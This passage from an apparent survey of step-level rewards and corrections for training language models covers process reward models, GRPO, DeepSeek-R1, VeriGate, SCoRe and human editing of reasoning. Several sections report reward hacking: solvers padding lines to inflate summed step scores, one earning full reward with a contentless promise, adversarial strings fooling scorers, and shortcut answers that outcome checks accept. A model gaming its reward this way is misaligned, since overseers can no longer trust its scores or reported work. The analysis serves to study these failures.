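| Gan and colleagues, 4 billion | People (20% of PRM800K) and outcomes | 73.5 | 57.1 | 65.8 |
| Qwen scorer, 7 billion | Continuations and a judge model, where they agree | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen scorer, 72 billion | Continuations and a judge model, where they agree | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, instructed to find the error | None specific to this task | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

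The best result comes from o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It can work through a solution before scoring it. A trained scorer typically reads the solution once and produces all its step scores together, so it needs much less computation to rank hundreds of solutions. General models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap between people and models on *PRMBench* may have narrowed or closed.

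## Training language models on step scores

Best-of-N selection leaves the solver unchanged, but reinforcement learning with step scores as the reward trains it to write more steps that score well. If the scorer gives high scores to a certain kind of bad step, the solver will learn to write that kind of step.

Partly for this reason, DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model, R1, to solve mathematics problems by scoring its final answers instead of its steps. Later methods use step scores again, but usually limit how much the solver can gain by exploiting the scorer's errors.

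### One result for every token

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and an answer checker gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The advantage of each solution is

A = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes every token of a solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

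Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to the algebra problem and 4 of them reach the correct answer, x = 6. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If one of the four correct solutions contains two sign errors that cancel, training reinforces both errors. Training also penalises the correct first line in the wrong solutions as much as the sign error in line 2.

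Much of this misplaced credit cancels out within the group. If all 16 solutions start with the same first line, the four pushes upwards and the 12 pushes downwards add up to zero. The faulty line 2 appears mostly in wrong solutions, so it becomes less likely. GRPO therefore assigns credit to steps, but only by comparing correct solutions with wrong ones.

If all 16 solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. This happens 85% of the time for a problem that the model solves in 1% of its attempts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters gets every solution in a group wrong. Before training, this happened for 45.6% of problems from the MATH collection, and after one pass through the training data it still happened for 39.9%. On a harder collection, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

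### Adding up the steps

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO with process supervision, in which a process reward model gives a reward at the end of each step. Training then needs a rule that turns these scores into credit for each token. One rule, which Agrawal and colleagues use, credits every token in step j with the score of that step plus the scores of all later steps:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

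Here rⱼ is the score of step j and S is the number of steps. An early step gets credit for making good later steps possible, but the sum also grows with S. The table applies the rule to the first line of three solutions to the algebra problem.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 | 3.86 |
| Wrong | 0.99, 0.12, 0.90, 0.95 | 2.96 |
| Wrong, with the last line repeated | 0.99, 0.12, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.91 |

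Repeating one line is enough to put the wrong solution ahead of the correct one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related weakness in which a model can exploit steps with falsely high scores. Under this rule, one such score also raises the credit of every step before it.

Other rules for combining step scores create different incentives. If the scores are averaged, a solver can raise the result by adding safe lines around a bad one. If the rule takes the product or the minimum, adding lines cannot raise the result, but the solver can score well by writing very little. If only the last step's score counts, earlier errors don't lower the result unless the scorer takes them into account when scoring that step.

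### An early mixed result

In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) tested several of these rules soon after OpenAI released its 800,000 human step labels. They trained two small reward models on the labels, one to score each step and the other to predict whether a solution contained any wrong step. They then used each reward model to train a solver with 1.3 billion parameters.

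Training on step scores raised accuracy on the school problems of GSM8K by up to 33% but lowered it on the harder MATH problems. Training on whole-solution scores raised accuracy on MATH by about 18% and lowered it on GSM8K. Pan and colleagues suggest that the small model they used to score steps could not evaluate complex mathematics well.

These are relative changes for a very weak solver. One variant, trained only on MATH problems, solved 2.6% of the MATH test problems, so an 18% change there would be less than half a percentage point. The best rule on GSM8K rewarded a solution for its single best step, which is strange because the wrong solution in the table above would earn 0.99, more than the correct one. Rewarding the average or minimum step score reduced accuracy on both sets of problems.

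Pan and colleagues combined the step scores into one reward at the end of each solution, so the experiment also did not test credit for individual steps. They left step-by-step rewards for future work.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

DeepSeek published the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. The company first trained a version of R1 called R1-Zero from a base model, without worked examples of reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

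During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches, although nobody had demonstrated or directly rewarded these.

Starting accuracy matters because GRPO compares successes with failures within a group of answers. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will get at least one right answer in a group of 16 about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's first attempts with smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME.

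The report gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps.
3. The solver inevitably learns to exploit a learned scorer, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the process.

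The second reason fits the evidence from human labelling, where even experts agreed less often on harder problems. The report gives no measurements for the failed experiments, so readers cannot tell how large the scorer was or how soon the solver began to exploit it. It also says these failures do not prove the method cannot work. It describes process reward models as good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but says their benefits in training were too small to justify the extra computation.

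The version published in *Nature* in September 2025 broadens the third objection. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, say they avoided all learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including outcome reward models. Their objection therefore applies to any grader that the model being trained can exploit, whether it grades steps or answers. They did use learned reward models to make the final R1 more helpful and harmless, where no program could check the result, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

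DeepSeek also gave R1 one reward for how it reasoned, which was for keeping to one language. It added this reward because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The reward made R1's reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" on other work with reinforcement learning. In August 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* still described automatic checks as the basis of reasoning training in mathematics and programming, where software can compare answers or run code. It lists GRPO as a widely used method. For tasks such as creative writing, developers use learned reward models, written marking criteria and language models as judges. The paper surveys published methods, and companies may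 train their latest models differently.

### How solvers exploit step scorers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem that DeepSeek described by testing openly available process reward models from Skywork and the Qwen team. The Qwen model was the 7-billion-parameter one that had done well at finding errors in *ProcessBench*.

In the first test, rewording an existing solution without changing the mathematics hardly affected its score. Adding a false assumption lowered the Qwen scorer's rating by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork scorer's by only 0.15. A second test used an optimiser to find short strings of text that raised the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, these strings raised the smaller Skywork scorer's average from 0.31 to 0.92. The same approach had little effect on the larger Skywork scorer and failed on the Qwen scorer.

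The Qwen scorer resisted this attack but was still exploited during reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained a solver with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using the Qwen scorer's lowest step score as the only reward for each solution. Within 100 training steps, the solver was getting the maximum reward of 1.0 by writing a single sentence that contained no errors and no mathematics, only a promise to solve the problem step by step.

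With the smaller Skywork scorer, the reward was the last step's score, which estimates the chance of success. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the solver wrote elaborate, faulty solutions and its accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded this solver's answers to new problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but the solver's accuracy was so low that this is weak evidence of better reasoning.

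AIME problems are very hard for a solver of this size, so training on final answers might also have taught it little. The experiment shows that solvers can exploit these scorers without being told to, but not how a solver trained on final answers would have done on the same problems.

### Step scores learned from outcomes

One way to keep step scores without step labels is to derive them from a model trained on outcomes. Zheng and colleagues call such scorers implicit process reward models. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the reward for a whole solution as

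log( probability under the trained model / probability under a reference model )

Training on right and wrong final answers makes the model give right solutions a high probability relative to a reference model, and wrong solutions a low one. A model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's is a sum with one term for each line, and each term serves as that line's score. If the trained model gives a faulty line a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.4, the line scores log(0.25), or about −1.4.

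These scorers outperformed the paper's baselines on MATH and required far fewer resources to develop. Adding the step labels from *Math-Shepherd* didn't improve them further. But those labels also come from final answers, through continuations, so we can't tell from this result whether human step labels would have helped.

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) uses this kind of scorer in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes PRIME as continually updating the scorer on outcome labels while the solver trains. This partly addresses DeepSeek's third objection, because the answer checker can supply new labels without human work as the solver finds new ways to exploit the scorer, though the updates still take computing power.

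### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, uses step scores when every answer in a group is wrong, because the model would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores, so a high step score cannot make a wrong answer rank above a right one.

The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on six mathematics tests after training on different rewards.

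| Reward | Step scores always used | Step scores used only when every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step (VeriGate) | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Ordinary GRPO, with no step scores, averaged 24.8%. Step scores hurt performance when they replaced the answer checker but helped slightly when they only filled in for it. Limiting them to this second role mattered more than how credit was assigned.

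The paper reports headline gains of about 20% for this solver and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, which are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the smaller solver's gain came from one test, on which accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. An improved version of GRPO that also used only final answers averaged 26.6%, close to VeriGate's result.

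VeriGate subtracts the group's average from each step's credit, so a bonus that every step receives has no effect. Training can still reward padding, because padding raises the credit of the padded solutions more than the others. The subtraction can also discourage late steps that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose every solution in the group has four steps that each score 1. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and those of the steps after it, so the credits are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The average is 2.5, and training discourages the last two steps.

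Agrawal and colleagues also checked their solver with the *Math-Shepherd* scorer, which was not used in its training. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.14, compared with 0.03 for the solver trained on multiplied step scores. The researchers see this as a sign of better reasoning, but both solvers got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this test, so the better scores did not bring more correct answers.

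### Checking steps against a reference solution

A rule-based scorer is harder to exploit than a learned one. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded a 0.5-billion-parameter model for each calculation that matched one in the reference solution to a GSM8K problem. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They compared this with a reward for the final answer and with mixtures of the two.

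| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Step rewards alone beat outcome rewards alone by 10 percentage points, which is consistent with the idea that detailed feedback helps most when a solver is weak. But the step reward also uses more information. As in the parity proof, it relies on the intermediate values of a worked solution, which most new problems don't have.

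According to the paper's abstract, step rewards also produced more valid reasoning, but the paper's own measurements contradict this. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the solutions from the model trained on steps alone were logically sound throughout, compared with 40% for the model trained on outcomes. The step-trained model's solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions, by about 6.5 steps compared with 3.6. Palandye and colleagues describe them as wordy, with repeated steps, despite the length penalty.

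The mixture with 90% weight on steps did best on these measures. 60% of its solutions were sound, and the length difference was 3.5 steps. A small reward for the answer may have been enough to discourage padding, though 45 problems are too few to be sure.

### Right answers by wrong methods

Outcome rewards also have a weakness, since they give full marks to any solution that ends in the right answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that replaced an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits. A panel of language models judged the solutions.

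Solutions contained a shortcut 2.2% of the time on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among solutions that reached the right answer on the two harder sets, the share with a shortcut was highest for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model (44.1%), and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (8.2%).

Ren and colleagues then told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. With the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

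Some of these shortcuts are arguably good mathematics. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so the matching product proves the answer is right.

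The panel's judgments were also imprecise. On about 300 expert-labelled solutions, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts, and the experts found no shortcut in a third of the solutions it flagged. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported. The rates may not be lower bounds for models with low rates, where false alarms could make up much of the total.

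The study tested finished models, so it cannot show that outcome rewards caused the shortcuts. It does show that an answer checker would reward such solutions if they came up in training. Labels for individual steps might not help much, because the model may correctly check each number it tries. The fault is in what the solution leaves out, which a judge can see only by reading the whole solution.

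### Training a judge of whole proofs

DeepSeek returned to learned judges in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that final-answer rewards let some faulty reasoning through and can't be used for the many problems that ask for a proof and have no final answer to check.

Shao and colleagues trained a judge to read a complete proof, list its faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the judge earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But the judge could still earn reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the result. The average quality of the first judge's fault lists, as rated by the second, rose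 from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first judge's scores stayed as accurate as before.

The judge then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. After each proof, this model also has to list the faults in its own work and score it. Its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its fault list)

The table assumes that the fault list is perfect whenever the model scores its own proof correctly.

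| Proof | The model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.24 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.76 |
| Correct | Correct | 1 |

Admitting a failure pays better than hiding it, but finding the fault and repairing it before finishing pays best.

As the proofs improved, people found it harder to spot their faults. Shao and colleagues had the judge examine each new proof many times and used further checks to confirm the faults it reported. A proof got the top score only if no examination found a confirmed fault. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic scores replaced human ones entirely.

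The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs, so these results do not depend on the judge's grading. To produce the proofs, the model kept a pool of candidates for each problem, checked each candidate 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect the judge's use in selecting proofs as well as in training.

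This judge gives one score for the whole proof, but the score depends on the reasoning. The score resembles the whole-solution labels in Lightman and colleagues' experiments, which marked a solution as correct only if every step was right. This approach also avoids DeepSeek's first objection to process reward models, since nobody has to divide the proof into steps.

### Proof checkers

Proof checkers such as Lean can check steps without people or a learned judge. The solver writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every inference follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists acceptance by a formal checker among the rewards that do not require a person to judge each attempt.

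A checker would reject line 2 of the algebra example because 10 − 2(x − 3) does not equal 10 − 2x − 6. It would also reject a solution in which two sign errors cancel. It usually reports where a proof fails, so it can label individual steps as well as judge the whole proof. Padding and confident language do not increase the reward if it depends only on whether the proof is accepted.

The checker does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone translates the problem wrongly, a solver can receive full reward for proving an easier theorem. The method also works only for tasks that people can express formally, which excludes most writing and most work with web pages or other tools.

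## Experiments that correct a language model's steps

Several recent projects replace a language model's bad reasoning steps with better ones, much as robot operators replace a robot's bad actions. In the projects that retrain the model, a stronger language model supplies the corrections. People also edit models' reasoning, but mostly while using a model, and their edits change the answer they get without retraining the model.

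Models trained on corrections have done somewhat better than models that only copied demonstrations. As with robots, the best results came from combining corrections with a reward for success.

### Taking over a software task

A language model can take as many as 80 turns to fix a bug. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, and the computer returns the result. An early mistake, such as looking in the wrong file, can lead to more mistakes in later turns.

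In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have a weaker student model begin multi-turn tasks and a stronger expert model finish them.

1. The student starts a task, and the software picks a random turn, up to the 30th, for the switch.
2. At that turn, the expert takes over. It sees everything the student did, rewritten in the expert's usual format, with no sign that another model did it.
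3. The expert works until it submits a fix or runs out of turns.
4. The software runs tests on the fix and discards the attempt if any test fails. It also discards attempts that the student finished before the switch.
5. The student trains to reproduce the expert's turns. Its own earlier turns serve only as context.

In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

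DAgger would instead ask the expert what it would do at each of the student's turns, while the student continued with its own actions. Nobody could test those isolated answers, because the expert never follows them through, whereas a full takeover ends in a fix that the software can test.

This method loses DAgger's guarantee, as Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge. After the switch, the expert's actions determine which situations come next, so much of the training data comes from situations the student might not reach alone. The researchers also collected the takeovers in advance, so as the student learned, its part of each attempt became less typical of its current behavior.

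They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. The student had 32 billion parameters, and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Training added to the student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
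| As above, but copying the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| As above, but keeping repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

Each of the last two rows differs from the 40.0% version in one way. With 2,000 demonstrations and no takeovers, the student solved about 34.4%, so replacing half of the demonstrations with takeovers added 4.6 percentage points, or 23 tasks. The takeovers also contained fewer turns to copy, since the student had controlled the start of each attempt.

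Copying the student's own turns eliminated almost all of the gain, even though every attempt had passed its tests. Attempts in which a model repeated a command or read files over and over also did harm. They made up about 4% of the takeovers here and 8% in an experiment with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter student. On a related test, the smaller student solved 13.3% of tasks before training, 11% after training that included these attempts, and 17% after training that excluded them. A test of the final fix cannot detect such repetition if the model eventually succeeds.

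Lauffer and colleagues also report that later switches helped more, but the differences could easily be chance. Students trained on switches in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the 500 tasks, so the largest difference is eight tasks.

### Mixing teacher and student turns

A takeover can also last a single turn. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), either the teacher or the student is chosen at random, with weighted odds, to act in each turn. The teacher also writes down what it would do in every turn the student takes, and the student trains on all of the teacher's answers. This is close to the original DAgger, with a language model in place of the expert.

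The teacher controlled every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. These shares are far above the 1% limit that DAgger's bound implies for tasks of up to 100 turns. At 60%, the student controls any given run of five turns only about 1% of the time, so the data contain many short slips and few long stretches without the teacher's help.

The study also tested a version in which the student acts alone for up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes, much like the method of Lauffer and colleagues. Unlike that method, this version also trains the student on the teacher's answers for the student's own turns, and it keeps every attempt that ends in a valid submission, whether or not the fix works.

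Another comparison was with on-policy distillation, in which the student works alone and the teacher grades each token that the student writes. The grade is

log( teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for the token )

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did, training makes it more likely. In this form, on-policy distillation resembles very detailed step labels, because the teacher grades the student's tokens without replacing them. It requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies often keep private.

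The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, excluding the 34 out of 500 that did not run on the researchers' system.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
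| Teacher and student turns mixed | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixing turns solved about 18 more tasks than on-policy distillation with the smaller student and 17 more with the larger one. This is one of the few comparisons between corrections and grades from the same teacher, but the two methods also put the student in different situations. During on-policy distillation, a weak student often goes wrong early, and the teacher then grades many later turns that make no progress on the task.

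The students that copied demonstrations had less data: they learned from 684 successful attempts, while the mixed method collected 512 attempts in each of five rounds and then dropped those without a valid submission. The researchers also compared the methods on equal amounts of data, using the smaller student and 100 of the test tasks. The student trained on mixed turns solved 26% of the tasks, while the one trained on demonstrations peaked at 20% and then fell slightly as the researchers added more. Extra data doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage, although a difference of six tasks is small.

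The weak result for reinforcement learning has a simpler explanation. It started from students that solved few tasks, and it trained on only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods. The untrained 4-billion-parameter student submitted a fix in about half of its attempts. Reinforcement learning hardly changed that rate, whereas every form of training with a teacher raised it above 97%. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so it should do better if the student first learns the basics from demonstrations.

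### Correcting only the first mistake

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*. In their method, SCoRe, the student does most of the work. After some training on demonstrations, it attempts a whole problem, using a search engine or running short programs as needed. If its answer is wrong, the teacher reviews the attempt using the correct answer, finds the first wrong step and replaces only that step. The student then continues from there. The teacher can intervene up to five times, and the software keeps the corrected attempt if the final answer is right.

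In the algebra example, the teacher would rewrite only line 2. Most of the corrected attempt would still be the student's own work, so it should be easier for the student to learn than a full solution by a much larger model.

The student first copies half of the corrected attempts. It then practises on the other half by reinforcement learning, starting just before its original mistake. In the algebra example, it would start after line 1 and could earn these rewards:

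- the full reward for reaching x = 6
- 0.5 for a wrong final answer if line 2 matches the teacher's correction
- 0.1 for a wrong final answer if line 2 is in the right format and differs from both the original mistake and the correction
- nothing for repeating the mistake

Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher. They tested a 7-billion-parameter student on eight sets of mathematics and factual questions, and an 8-billion-parameter student on four sets of harder search tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

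| Training | Mathematics and facts | Harder search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Copying first-error corrections | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| Demonstrations, then outcome rewards (GRPO) | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| Demonstrations, then outcome rewards (ARPO, a method for tool users) | 49.2 | 25.8 |
| Demonstrations, then a reward for the share of good steps | – | 25.5 |
| On-policy distillation | – | 24.2 |
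| Corrections, then practice from the mistake (full SCoRe) | 52.3 | 30.5 |
| The teacher, without extra training | 51.1 | 27.3 |

With the same number of training tasks, copying corrections beat copying demonstrations by about 3 points. But on mathematics and factual questions, outcome rewards did better than copying corrections once the student had learned from demonstrations. Most of the reinforcement learning results in that column come from another group's paper, so small differences mean little.

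Copying corrections and rewarding good steps gave almost the same score on the search tasks. A language model supplied both the corrections and the step judgements, so neither kind of feedback had a clear advantage from its source. But the student copied the corrections and used the judgements as a reward, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the training method.

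Lyu and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed, using the same training data. Starting practice from the beginning of each problem lowered the average score on mathematics and factual questions from 52.3 to 48.4. Removing the smaller rewards for the corrected step lowered it to 49.7. The corrections therefore seem to have helped most by showing where the student should practise. Doubling the number of corrected attempts that the student copied brought no clear gain.

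They prove that the student's total error grows only linearly with the horizon, assuming that training succeeds in producing a student that rarely disagrees with the teacher in the situations it reaches by itself. They present the bound as a comparison under standard assumptions, not as a guarantee for real systems.

A right answer also does not prove that the correction was good reasoning. One question asked which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" had earned. The student found that members of Deep Purple had won an Ivor Novello Award and answered with that. The answer key said "Rock and Roll Hall of Fame", so the teacher replaced the step with a search for that answer. The student then gave the expected answer, and the attempt counted as a successful correction. But the student's first answer was reasonable, because the question gave no way to tell which award its author had in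 mind.

### People who edit a model's reasoning

*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users edit a model's written reasoning as they would a document. The software highlights the changes, shortens the text before them and removes most of the text after them. A second model condenses what remains into a hint. The solver then uses the hint to answer the original question from the start, rather than continuing from the edited line.

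In one physics problem, weights of 10 N and 6 N hang from the two ends of a string over pulleys. The model treated them as if they were at rest, found two different values for the tension and took the average, 8 N. A user added that the heavier weight pulls the lighter one along and that the 4 N difference accelerates both, with the force divided between them in proportion to their masses. The lighter weight's share is 4 × 6/16 = 1.5 N, so the tension is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 N. The model solved the problem on its next attempt.

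The main test used 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions. The solver got 54.2% right at first. After one round of corrections, this rose to 65.2% when the feedback came as a chat message and 74.9% when it came as an edit. Edits fixed about 45% of the initial failures, compared with 24% for chat. After four rounds, the solver had 86.7% right with edits and 80.4% with chat.

Most of these corrections came from a program that had access to reference solutions and stood in for the user. On 200 hard questions that the solver had failed, corrections from students led to 172 right answers within four rounds, and the program's corrections led to 150. Zhou and colleagues regard this as close enough for the program to replace people. In a small user study, people took less time per correction with edits than with chat and were more satisfied, but the paper does not give the number of participants.

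The chat feedback was not always sound either. In one published example, it wrongly stated that a steeper line on a graph of voltage against current means a lower internal resistance for a power source. The solver had correctly said that a steeper line means a higher resistance, but it accepted the false rule and then reached the expected answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method carries a similar risk, because a model that follows edits closely will also follow wrong ones. The second model can also introduce errors. In 79 of 617 cases, its hint did not faithfully preserve the user's edit, and the success rate of corrections fell from 89% to 70%.

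*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) displays a model's reasoning as a diagram with one box per step. Users can mark a step as wrong, delete it and everything that follows from it, or add a step of their own. The model then continues from the remaining steps and any the user added. In one problem about the number of legs on a farm, the model correctly counted 98 for the animals but then added two for the farmer. After the user deleted that step, the model gave the right answer.

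With Llama-2-70B, an older model, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on GSM8K's school math problems, from 79.5% to 94.1% on multi-step general-knowledge questions, and from 68% to 92% on planning tasks. But the 24 participants had backgrounds in computing or related fields and could probably have solved many of these problems alone. Those in the comparison group could see the model's reasoning but could only accept its answer or ask for a new one, so some of the gain must come from what the participants knew. The study had no group that corrected the model by chat or worked without the model.

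Yoo (2025), in *Co-CoT*, proposes a prompt that instructs an ordinary chatbot to number its steps, ask for edits and rework any later steps that depend on an edited one. The paper also suggests storing each original step with the user's revision and using these pairs to steer later answers. The pairs could serve as training data, as a robot operator's takeovers do. The paper reports no experiments and illustrates the prompt with one conversation about treating minority dialects fairly.

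None of these three projects retrained the solver on people's rewritten steps, so they don't show how much a solver would learn from human corrections of single steps. Zhou and colleagues trained only the model that condenses the edits. Lightman and colleagues' labellers wrote some replacement steps in an early phase, but the experiments used the labels to train scorers.

### What carries over from robots

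Some of the robot findings also hold for text. Takeovers improved performance more than the same number of additional demonstrations, and a single batch was enough to show a gain. Copying the learner's own steps was risky in both fields. It erased nearly all of the larger software student's gain but made no difference to the smaller student, and it ruined the strawberry-picking robot's performance but hardly affected the fridge-opening robot. In both SCoRe and HIL-SERL, corrections worked best when combined with a success reward.

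Correcting a language model's steps improved on demonstrations by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with an average of about 36 points in Ai and colleagues' robot experiments. The proofs about copying predict a smaller benefit for text than for motor control, but the tests also differed. The robots were tested on the same task they had practised, while the language models faced new problems, where a correction from one problem may not apply to the next.

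A mistake in text can also be erased. SCoRe returns to the first wrong step, which in the cable task would mean redoing the crooked grip at step 120. A robot operator who notices the jam at step 200 has to deal with the jammed plug, and RaC's recovery segments teach the robot to do that. A student trained by SCoRe sees how to avoid its mistake but gets little practice in recovering from one. The software students trained by Lauffer and colleagues do get this practice, because their earlier turns and file changes remain in place when the expert takes over.

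Machine teachers also remove the main obstacle to using DAgger with people, which is that someone has to label every step. A language model can write the next command for every turn, whether or not anyone carries it out, and it doesn't get tired or react late. In SCoRe, the teacher needed only about 800 tokens for a single correction in mathematics and 1,300 in a search task.

These methods all need a teacher that is better than the student, which is a problem when the student is already one of the strongest models. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that the teacher could be a person, a model with more computing time for each answer, or a model that receives hints. SCoRe's teacher already had the answer key, and the Deep Purple question shows how a correction from a teacher with such help can hint at the answer.

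## Whether the resulting systems are easier to understand

Supporters of step-by-step feedback often argue that it makes a system more interpretable as well as more accurate. They use the word for three different claims:

1. People can read the steps.
2. The steps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the answer or the movement.
3. People can find the step that failed and fix it.

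There is good evidence for the first claim and some for the third. The evidence for the second is weak, and penalising a model for mentioning certain things in its reasoning can make that reasoning less faithful.

A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A model that saw the algebra problem during training might recall that x = 6 and write four correct lines to go with it. Anyone could read those lines, but they wouldn't have produced the answer. A robot trained with RECAP writes nothing, but a sudden fall in its value curve could help an engineer find the crooked grip.

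### Who makes these claims

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called process supervision "more likely to produce interpretable reasoning" because it encourages a model to follow a process that people have approved. Outcome supervision may reward a process that nobody would approve, and OpenAI considers it generally harder to scrutinise. The announcement's results don't test the claim about interpretability, because they count correct final answers, and OpenAI says it is unknown how far they extend beyond mathematics. The closest evidence is the fall in reasoning errors that Uesato and colleagues measured in 2022. They measured whether the written steps were correct, but not whether those steps reflected how the model reached its answer.

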